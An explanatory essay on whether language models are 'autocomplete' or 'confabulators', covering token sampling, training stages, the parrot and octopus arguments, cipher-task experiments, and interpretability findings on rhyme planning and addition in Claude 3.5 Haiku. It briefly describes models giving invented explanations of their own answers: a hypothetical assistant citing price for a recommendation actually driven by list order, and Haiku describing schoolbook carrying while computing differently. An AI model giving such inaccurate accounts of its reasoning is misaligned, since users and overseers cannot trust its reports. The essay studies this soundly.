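# Is a language model an autocomplete or a confabulator? What the two descriptions get right and wrong

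## How a language model writes, and where the two descriptions come from

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text and can use them to generate text. The assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Some critics call a language model "autocomplete" because its developers train it to predict text and it writes by adding one likely word after another. Others call it a "confabulator" because it can state an invented fact, or an invented reason for its own answer, as fluently as a true one. Both descriptions began as loose comparisons, but people now use each to make several different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

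### Writing one token at a time

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an integer. The model then predicts which tokens should come next, as the programmer Simon Willison puts it on his weblog. More exactly, it gives every token in its vocabulary (the fixed list of tokens it can read and write) a probability of being the next one, and these probabilities add up to 1.

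Suppose the text so far is "The library closes at" and, for simplicity, that only four tokens could follow, with these invented probabilities: "five" 0.4, "noon" 0.3, "six" 0.2 and "dusk" 0.1. A simple program picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "five" comes up four times in ten. If it draws "noon", it adds that to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for what follows, where a full stop might now get 0.8. The cycle repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the text. No step in the cycle looks up any library's hours. If the closing time is right, either the earlier text included it, training left some trace of it in the network's numbers, or the draw was lucky.

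The draw has an adjustable setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the probabilities as they are. At a temperature of T, it raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 raises "five" from 0.4 to about 0.53 and lowers "dusk" from 0.1 to about 0.03. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, and the results can be poor. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2015) tried this with a small network trained on the investor Paul Graham's essays, which wrote one character at a time. It got stuck in an endless loop, repeating "they were all the same thing that was a startup".

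Taking the most likely token at each step also doesn't always produce the most likely text. In the library example, "five" has a probability of 0.4 and "noon" has 0.3. But if the most likely continuation of "five" is "o'clock", with a probability of 0.4, then "five o'clock" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If a full stop follows "noon" with a probability of 0.8, the two together have a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) lists this gap among the method's weaknesses and credits the point to Bachmann and Nagarajan. So the common claim that a model "just outputs the most likely words" is slightly inaccurate, even leaving aside questions about intelligence.

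### From base model to assistant

The probabilities come from training. Karpathy explains the principle with a network that learns to spell "hello". The word supplies four exercises: after "h" comes "e", after "he" comes "l", after "hel" comes another "l", and after "hell" comes "o". In his example, the untrained network is shown "h" and gives the wrong letter "o" the top score of 4.1 and the right letter "e" only 2.2. Training adjusts every number in the network slightly to raise the score of "e", perhaps to 2.3, and repeats this many times. The two exercises that end in "l" have different answers, so the network has to keep track of the earlier letters as well as the last one.

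Today's models do the same with tokens, on a vastly larger body of text. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training adjusts the network's numbers, written θ, to make this sum small:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each term is a penalty for giving the actual next token too low a probability. If the library sentence continued with "five", the penalty is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If it continued with "dusk", the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), most major models still share this objective, though they differ in size and data.

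Developers make an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In instruction tuning, the base model learns from example answers to do what a user asks. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, people or programs score them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of reasoning-trained models use reinforcement learning to get the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) explains that developers add it because pretraining favours whatever reduces uncertainty about the next token, which is not enough to make a model do what its user wants.

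A base model and an assistant can respond differently to the same prompt. For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper installed GPT-2, a base model OpenAI created in 2019, on a laptop. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880", with no question mark. GPT-2 treated the words as the middle of a sentence and continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", adding that this person, whom it did not name, "was elected to Congress in 1887". (The president in 1880 was Rutherford B. Hayes, and no president resigned until Richard Nixon did in 1974.) When Piper added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 produced a story about a Mrs. Taylor who buried an old question among some documents. The assistant Claude responded with a poem that began with Hayes.

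According to Piper, the model didn't answer because a fragment like "who was the president in 1880" more often precedes further detail about the person than a name. The false details are weaker evidence because, as Piper says, a model small enough for a laptop predicts poorly. A base model can also produce answers when they are the likely continuation. GPT-3, a much larger base model that OpenAI released in 2020, continued a prompt about a Russian mercenary group with a series of questions and answers, all on topic.

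Post-training changes the probabilities, often drastically, but not the writing cycle. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes a model, in reinforcement learning terms, as a policy that at each step takes the text so far and selects one token as its next action. Claude's poem about Hayes was generated one token at a time, as was the story of Mrs. Taylor.

### "Autocomplete" and the parrot

The word "autocomplete" comes from phones and email programs that offer to finish a sentence. In October 2019 John Seabrook connected such software with GPT-2 in "The Next Word", a *New Yorker* article that Language Log's *Danger: Demo!* discussed. Seabrook wrote about finishing an email with the Tab key, and the magazine ended every section with GPT-2's prediction of what would come next. The historian Dan Cohen, in the newsletter Humane Ingenuity, called these passages "computational autocomplete".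 At that point the word was not an insult but a fair description of what the software had done.

Three years later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the term to argue that GPT-3 certainly did not understand language. In a 2022 Undark interview, *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI*, he called GPT-3 "an autocomplete system" and compared it with a phone's text suggestions. He said that if asked in 2022 who the American president was, GPT-3 might well answer Donald Trump, because Trump appeared in its training text more often than Joe Biden. Here "autocomplete" means that the system relies on how often things appear in its training data rather than on knowledge of the world.

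In *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, the economist Nikos Askitas (2025) gives a more careful version of the sceptical view. He likens a language model to an autoregressive model, the standard tool for forecasting the next value of a price or an index from earlier values. The comparison is compatible with language models writing sentences nobody has written before. A fitted forecasting model also produces values that were not in its data, but they lie close to the regression line, so they are new without being surprising. The model fails when something happens that the past data did not contain. Nobody could have predicted the 2015 crash in Volkswagen's share price from earlier prices, because the cheating on emissions tests that caused it was still secret. Askitas expects language models to fail in the same way on anything truly new.

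By then the phrase had many variants. Piper lists "word guessing program" and "spicy autocomplete", and quotes the *Atlantic* writer Tyler Austin Harper, who says the models make "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another".

"Stochastic parrot" is older than most of these and makes a different point. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, which is mostly about the problems with ever larger models, including energy use, biased training text and the lack of anyone accountable for what a machine writes. The phrase appears in a passage on why readers mistake machine output for meaningful text. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities ("stochastic" refers to chance) but "without any reference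 to meaning". Emily Bender, a linguist, told Tech Brew, in *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), that the metaphor was about not being fooled by such output.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) points out that the parrot charge and the autocomplete charge are separate, so one could be true without the other. Real parrots imitate sounds and predict nothing, while a machine that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to what they mean. The parrot charge is about meaning, and it is still in dispute. *Parrots vs. Sparks* (Computer History Museum, 2025) summarises a March 2025 debate about it between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. Bender held that what a chatbot writes makes sense only because its readers supply the sense. Bubeck answered that one can judge a system's understanding only by probing how deep it goes, and he called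 the models both parrot and spark.

### From "hallucination" to "confabulation"

Machine learning researchers first used "hallucination" as a neutral or positive term. Eric Mjolsness used it in the title of his doctoral thesis, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (1986). Around 2000, computer vision researchers used it for a technique that sharpens a blurry image by adding plausible pixels. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) describes how the word also came to mean an error. In computer vision, it now also refers to detecting objects that are not in the picture. In language research, it refers to output like that of some translation systems in 2017, which was fluent but unrelated to the source text. Karpathy had already applied the word to a language model in 2015. After a network trained on Wikipedia pages produced a link to a Yahoo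 address, Karpathy told readers that the address did not exist because "the model just hallucinated it".

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the term spread into medicine, law and the newspapers, and its meaning broadened. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases, retrieved 3,753 records and found 333 that offered a definition. The definitions varied, and some contradicted each other. This report uses the word as a neutral name for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact.

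Psychiatrists and psychologists objected to calling a language model's errors hallucinations, because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. They proposed "confabulation", the clinical term for a false memory that a person produces without intending to deceive. The faculty post *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) argued that none of these errors comes from misperceiving the user's prompt. A few months later, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) made the same proposal in a medical journal, in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. They conceded that the word was less familiar and less evocative, but argued that it describes how a model fills in details from learned patterns, without implying consciousness.

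### Three claims about autocomplete, two about confabulation

A person who calls a language model autocomplete may be describing its training objective, which is to predict the next token, or its output, which appears one token at a time. They may also be claiming that the computation inside the network, which turns the text into probabilities for the next token, relies on little more than which words tend to follow which. Older language models did work like that, predicting each word from the few before it, usually five or fewer.

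Much of the disagreement comes from treating these claims as interchangeable. Piper argues that today's assistants are not simply next-token predictors, because prediction was only the first step of their training. A reader commented that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that later training only shifts the distribution of predictions. Piper is right that the objective changed, and the reader is right that the model still produces its output token by token, but neither fact establishes what the network computes.

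Grzankowski and colleagues use two comparisons to separate claims about a model's objective from claims about its computation. For the objective, they compare Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started to develop it as one, whereas WD-40, they say, remains a water displacer however many people use it as a lubricant. They argue that post-training makes language models like Play-Doh, because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice. For the computation, they compare a model trained on baseball with one trained on baking. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why only the first can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. Explaining that requires knowing what each network has learned.

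The confabulation claim also has two meanings. Most people who make it mean that models invent facts, such as a court case that never took place. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random draw can change them. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, on one run and the wrong one, G12D, on another. A model that repeats a common misconception every time is also wrong, but it does not confabulate in this narrower sense.

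The other claim is that models invent reasons. Psychologists also call it confabulation when people sincerely give a false explanation of their own behaviour, and a model can produce an explanation as easily as any other text. Suppose an assistant recommends one of two flights because being listed first made that flight the more probable answer. When the user asks why, the assistant cites the lower price. Even if the flight is cheaper, that explanation of the recommendation is false.

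## What follows from the fact that models predict the next word

Everyone in the dispute over "autocomplete" agrees that pretraining teaches a network to predict text. Some critics conclude that such a network cannot understand what it writes. Defenders reply that very little follows, because any source of text, including a person, can be described as a next-word predictor. The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the critics' best argument, which is about what a network can learn from text rather than how it writes.

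### The octopus argument

That argument comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and write it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, what a speaker wants to get across by using e. Understanding, in their definition, is recovering i from e. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window.

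Knowing the dictionary meanings of words is often not enough to understand what a speaker intends. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language can learn neither dictionary meanings nor speakers' intents.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually predicts B's replies with great accuracy. Then O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

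O handles small talk well. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but B used to answer similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well accept the reply, but only because A assumes somebody meant something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O cannot connect these words to any objects and can't give useful help. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed in a similar plea.

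Bender and Koller also give two narrower cases. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs, and someone then asks it to run one. Or suppose a model trains on English text and a separate pile of unlabelled photographs, and someone asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair, and say that this is their point. The training data lacks the link between the form and what it is about, and more of the same data would not supply it. They say that children don't learn language from form alone either, and give the example of Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television but don't pick up German from it.

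A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued from the same premise that models write "without any reference to meaning." According to the paper, readers don't notice because they make sense of any text by forming a partial picture of its writer and of what they and the writer both know, even when it has no writer. The paper says a language model's text is not grounded in an intent to communicate, a model of the reader's mind or any model of the world. The claim about a model of the world is the easiest to check, since researchers can look for one inside a network.

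### The critics' position in 2026

Bender still holds this view. The encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. If the user typed "You hate me", ELIZA could answer "What makes you think I hate you?". Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked that people who knew it was a program still confided in it. Bender grants that language models are more complex, but says "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form".

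In a footnote on reasoning in the article, Bender proposes that a language model is modelling the distribution of word forms in text and repeatedly outputting likely next words, and that the people who test it misread this as reasoning. Bender also objects that claims about a model's capabilities extrapolate from its scores on finite sets of test questions, and says these claims have no support without a theory of how the system gets those answers right.

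In a lecture that February, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), Bender argued that "the meaning is not in the text". For example, a person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks a friend if it is raining. The friend says yes. The person concludes that the friend recommends the umbrella, and the friend answers, "I didn't say that." The two of them have to settle what the friend meant, because the word "yes" doesn't settle it.

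Other critics defend different claims under the same label. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the parrots paper, says in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026) that the phrase was meant to name a logical error, in which people infer that a fluent machine is intelligent because they associate fluent language with intelligence. The inference is bad, though its conclusion could still be true. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026) reads the phrase as a description of systems that produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability, and admits that this is probably not quite the original claim. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, are concerned with in what sense the models work and to whose detriment, rather than whether they work. None of these claims requires models to perform badly, so better models don't refute them. *Hunting Undead Stochastic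 Parrots* objects, with some justification, that the critique is wrong on some readings and right on others because nobody defined it clearly.

### Any text can come one word at a time

The formal reply to the autocomplete claim uses the chain rule of probability. The probability of a two-token text is the probability of the first token times the probability of the second given the first. For a text of any length:

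$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Any probability distribution over texts can be expressed as a series of next-word predictions, whatever process the texts come from. For example, a woman who always decides on a whole message before writing it might send "see you at noon" with a probability of 0.6, "see you at six" with 0.1 and "not today" with 0.3. An observer could describe her as a next-word predictor. Her first word is "see" with a probability of 0.7, and after "see you at" she writes "noon" with a probability of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.6, the probability of the whole message. The word-by-word description is exact, but it doesn't show that she planned the message.

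Next-token prediction can describe more than ordinary writing. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats each move in a chess game as a token and the whole game as a sentence. A grandmaster's games therefore also follow some next-token distribution, even though grandmasters think ahead.

In a paragraph headed "Not merely autocomplete", Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that, from a purely statistical perspective, the autocomplete view is no more informative than the fact that a human speaker also "produces one word at a time". They attribute models' false statements to trying to match the distribution of text, which would cause errors even in a system that did not write word by word.

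The qualification "ignoring computation" is important because the chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but not that a network can compute them. If a text states two large prime numbers and then their product, predicting the product only takes multiplication. If the same text gives the product first, predicting the primes means factoring it, which is far harder, even though the facts are the same. Writing from left to right can therefore be a handicap, and this is a better criticism than saying that a model "only" predicts the next word.

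### A table and an adding program

If the word-by-word description fits every process, we cannot use it to work out which process a model uses. Take two programs that continue the text "17 + 25 =". One looks up the answer in a table of sums and the other adds the numbers. Both give "42" a probability of 1, so both get a training penalty of −ln 1 = 0. If the table covers all 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, both programs score perfectly on a training text that contains only such sums. But after "317 + 425 =", the adding program outputs "742", while the lookup program finds no entry.

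So the objective doesn't determine the mechanism, but more varied training text narrows the possibilities. A lookup table for the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, far more than any network could hold, so a network that predicted these sums well would have to be doing something closer to addition. *Against LLM Reductionism* cites evidence that small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on addition can learn fully general algorithms. More broadly, Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* that the internal representations of next-word predictors correspond to "predictive sufficient statistics", summaries of the text so far that keep everything useful for predicting the rest.

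The phrase in Bender's footnote, "modelling the distribution of word forms", describes the table and the adding program equally well. One would have to add that the modelling is shallow for the phrase to compete with the hypothesis that a model reasons, and that claim needs evidence about the mechanism. Bender reasonably asks for a theory of how models get answers right, but both sides need one, because either program could have produced a correct "42".

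The example also weakens Bender and Koller's reply to the suggestion that O might keep up the deception if it read enough messages. They answer that people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That rules out a table of memorised replies, but not a procedure that works on messages O has never seen.

### What the reply leaves untouched

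These points don't refute the octopus argument, which doesn't depend on O using a table or writing one word at a time. However clever O is, it has never seen a coconut. If O worked out the rules of addition from the telegraph traffic, it could keep A's coconut accounts without knowing what a coconut is. The argument is about which information reaches the learner, and the chain rule doesn't affect that.

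How much the argument proves depends on the subject of the text. In arithmetic, "17 + 25 = 42" is itself a worked example, with both the question and the answer in the text. Bender and Koller discuss a similar objection about Java. Much of the code on GitHub comes with unit tests, which specify the output the code should give for a certain input. They accept that a learner could get at the meaning of Java from these tests, but say that its developer would have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. This answer seems weak, because predicting the expected output in a test is part of predicting the text, so ordinary pretraining already favours a network that gets it right. The argument is stronger for text about coconuts and bears, which only describes them.

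Salvaggio thinks that letting a chatbot check live information on whether a train has left changes little about meaning, because the train's position reaches the model as more text. But a photograph also reaches a network as a string of numbers, and Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs. So on their account, the train's position can't be ruled out as a source of meaning just because it arrives as symbols.

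Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. GPT-2's answer to the bear question fitted this prediction in 2019. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but they don't cleanly test the prediction because their developers trained them on more than raw text. Bender and Koller explicitly limit their argument to systems trained only to predict strings, and The Argument likewise says that the parrot label was coined for the model produced by the first training stage.

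One passage in Bender and Koller's paper suggests that no performance could settle the matter. It discusses systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. Anyone can say the same about any other task. This protects the argument from counterexamples, but it can then no longer be used to predict what a language model will be unable to do.

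### Where the training objective shows

The training objective has measurable effects. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, started from what next-word prediction rewards and worked out which tasks should be hard for a system that had learned it. ("Autoregression" here means next-word prediction.) They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the reasoning behind the tests is less dated.

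Most of the tasks have one right answer that a simple procedure will find, such as reversing a list of words or decoding a shift cipher. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The procedure for decoding it works equally well whether the hidden message is sensible or absurd, so the probability of the message should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would, using Bayes' rule:

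$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. The second factor matters because networks are rarely certain about the fit. If a model judged the fit perfectly, every wrong answer would get zero. To use invented numbers, suppose a coded word fits "chanted" with a probability of 0.9 and "changed" with 0.1, and "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so the wrong word scores higher. GPT-4 made this mistake when it wrote "changed" for a hidden sentence that said some names "were chanted for security reasons".

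For the main tests, the researchers took probable sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". They replaced some of the words with unlikely ones and then shuffled the result, which gave improbable strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". They also compared common versions of a task with rare ones that were no more complex. GPT-4's results included these:

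| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher (13 places) | Probable answer: 51% | Improbable answer: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable answer: 97% | Improbable answer: 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Probable answer: 83% | Improbable answer: 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Commonest variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |

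In the most striking result, GPT-4 decoded at least half of the ciphered messages correctly at each of the three shifts that are common on the internet, and under 3% at each of the other 22. The common shifts are 1, the simplest; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 once decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be". McCoy and colleagues explain that when a model can barely estimate how well any answer fits, it produces text that is common in general, such as famous quotations.

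A person who could decode a shift of 13 would probably manage 12 as well, so GPT-4 was evidently not applying the general procedure. But it had learned more than a table of memorised messages, since it decoded 13% of the shuffled sentences, which nobody would have posted in code. Claude 3 was also best at 13 but did well on some rare shifts, which suggests it had learned a more general method.

Accuracy usually depended much less on how common the question was than on how common the answer was. The exception was a task asking for public figures' birthdays, where accuracy depended heavily on how probable the name was. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the model must have seen the birthday in training to know it.

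McCoy and colleagues don't claim that language models are incapable of these tasks. They asked most of their questions without having the model work step by step. When they had GPT-4 work through the ciphers that way, its accuracy rose substantially, but common shifts and probable answers remained easier. They also warn that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour probable answers, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' view that the effect comes from learning the statistics of text and may have little to do with the order of writing. People also find probable sentences easier to process. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the effect is weaker in people, but they did not test any people.

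### The same tests on a reasoning-trained model

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the same group's earlier tests on a preview version of o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason and not only to predict text. If the earlier effects depended only on a model's final training stage, they should have disappeared in o1.

These effects shrank in o1 but did not disappear. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did far better than the older models on rare versions of tasks. For example, forming an acronym from the second letter of each word is much rarer than using the first letter, but o1 scored 99.9% on the rare version and 100% on the common one.

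Scores that high can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When the words to be sorted all began with "i", o1 did substantially better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but it did worse with 12 when the answer was less probable.

The researchers also measured difficulty by the number of tokens in o1's reasoning traces, which OpenAI reported even though it hid the traces themselves. On all four tasks where the researchers varied the probability of the answer, o1 used more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the acronym and cipher tasks than on the common versions, even though its accuracy was almost the same on both. Token counts hardly differed between the rare and common versions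 of the other three tasks.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. A model may drift towards probable text while it writes its reasoning trace, or it may favour a line of reasoning because its answer looks plausible. They could not see the traces, so they could not check either idea. As a remedy, they suggest letting the model run code. A short Python program shifts the letters in the same way whatever the message is.

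## What a model computes before it writes the next word

The cipher tests recorded what GPT-4 and o1 got right and wrong, but a lookup table and an adding program can give the same answers. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which one it resembles. Looking inside also lets them test the strongest version of the autocomplete claim, that the network relies on little more than which words tend to follow which.

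### Finding features and changing them

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token of the text, and each layer in turn updates these vectors. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens and a second step processes each token's vector separately. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that a token's vector at first encodes little more than the token itself. After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from this vector.

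The network's individual units are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got around this by training a second network to imitate the processing steps with simpler units called features. If $y^\ell$ is the output of the processing step in layer ℓ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the imitation, training makes this sum small:

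$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \text{a penalty for active features}$$

The first part makes the imitation accurate, and the second keeps nearly all the features at zero on any given text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the researchers trained 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. They labelled features mainly by reading the passages that activated them most, so a feature whose top passages were all about Texas would be labelled a Texas feature.

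A list of features doesn't explain a behaviour, because it leaves out how the features affect each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives this as the reason for studying circuits, which are groups of components that work together. Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later ones, which gives them a hypothesis about the circuit. They then test it in the original model by forcing some features up or down and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

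This last step matters because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher could probably predict many of its future outputs from its internal state, but the task needs no planning.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found active features representing Texas and tested whether they affected the answer.

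When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model wrote something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced only the middle step, turning down the Texas features and turning up California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain the new answer.

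However, Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, so the model used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time. They found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they examined.

The two-step route may be just two associations, one from Dallas to Texas and one from Texas and "capital" to Austin. But "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An account that lets a model chain associations through things the text never mentions is about more than which words follow which.

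The features also aren't tied to the words of one language. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and most of the features that seemed to work across languages were active on all three prompts. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a suitable synonym in each language, but the researchers had to add the new features at about six times their natural strength.

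### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to start the line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

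When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". Suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" from another poem affected the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it, since the "rabbit" features helped produce the "like" that introduced the comparison.

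In a sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, Haiku originally ended on "the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The researchers also list a "rabbit" line that ended with "a timid hare" among their examples of success.

All of this is compatible with writing one token at a time, because later steps can use what the model computed at the line break. A word it chooses there can therefore shape the whole line.

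It is less clear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their features missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) points out that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the experiment from end to end, because both the model and the features are proprietary.

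Researchers have run similar tests on models anyone can download, with mixed results. Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of models in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break. They then replaced that vector with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 27 billion adjustable numbers, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept drawing the rhyme from the last word of the first line and didn't use the information at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports the same contrast between two smaller models, Gemma2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

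Jacopin tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin replaced everything the model had computed at the line break, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Adding a feature for a rhyme word there usually made the model start the new line with that word. Jacopin calls these results "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", because the models were far smaller than Haiku and the features much coarser.

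Hanna and Ameisen found planning over a shorter distance in the Qwen-3 family. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model was right in more than 80% of the cases that required "an". It did worse when the researchers switched off features such as the one for "accountant". Making such features five times stronger helped models that had failed. But even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets.

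Some models choose a rhyme in advance, but a good rhyme is not evidence that a model did so. A model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the line fits the autocomplete description better, although it still has to match the sound of a word in the previous line.

### Two routes to a sum

Haiku answers "36+59=" by two main routes at once. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits. In this route, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. The two routes together give 95.

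When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the 6 at the end of 36, the model confidently answered 98, which was about the right size but had the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for the 9 instead gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number disrupted the model's estimate of the sum's size but not its calculation of the last digit.

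This is neither the lookup table nor the adding program from the earlier comparison. The model has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as many people have, and it uses them as part of a method for adding larger ones. Ameisen and colleagues describe this method as a set of connected rules of thumb "rather than a coherent procedural program". (Haiku itself, when asked, described the carrying method taught in schools.)

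The feature for 6 and 9 also works in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. They also found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995, the year the model predicted. When the researchers swapped in a feature for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998, a mistake the model would not have made if it had simply memorised the citation.

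### A board the network never saw

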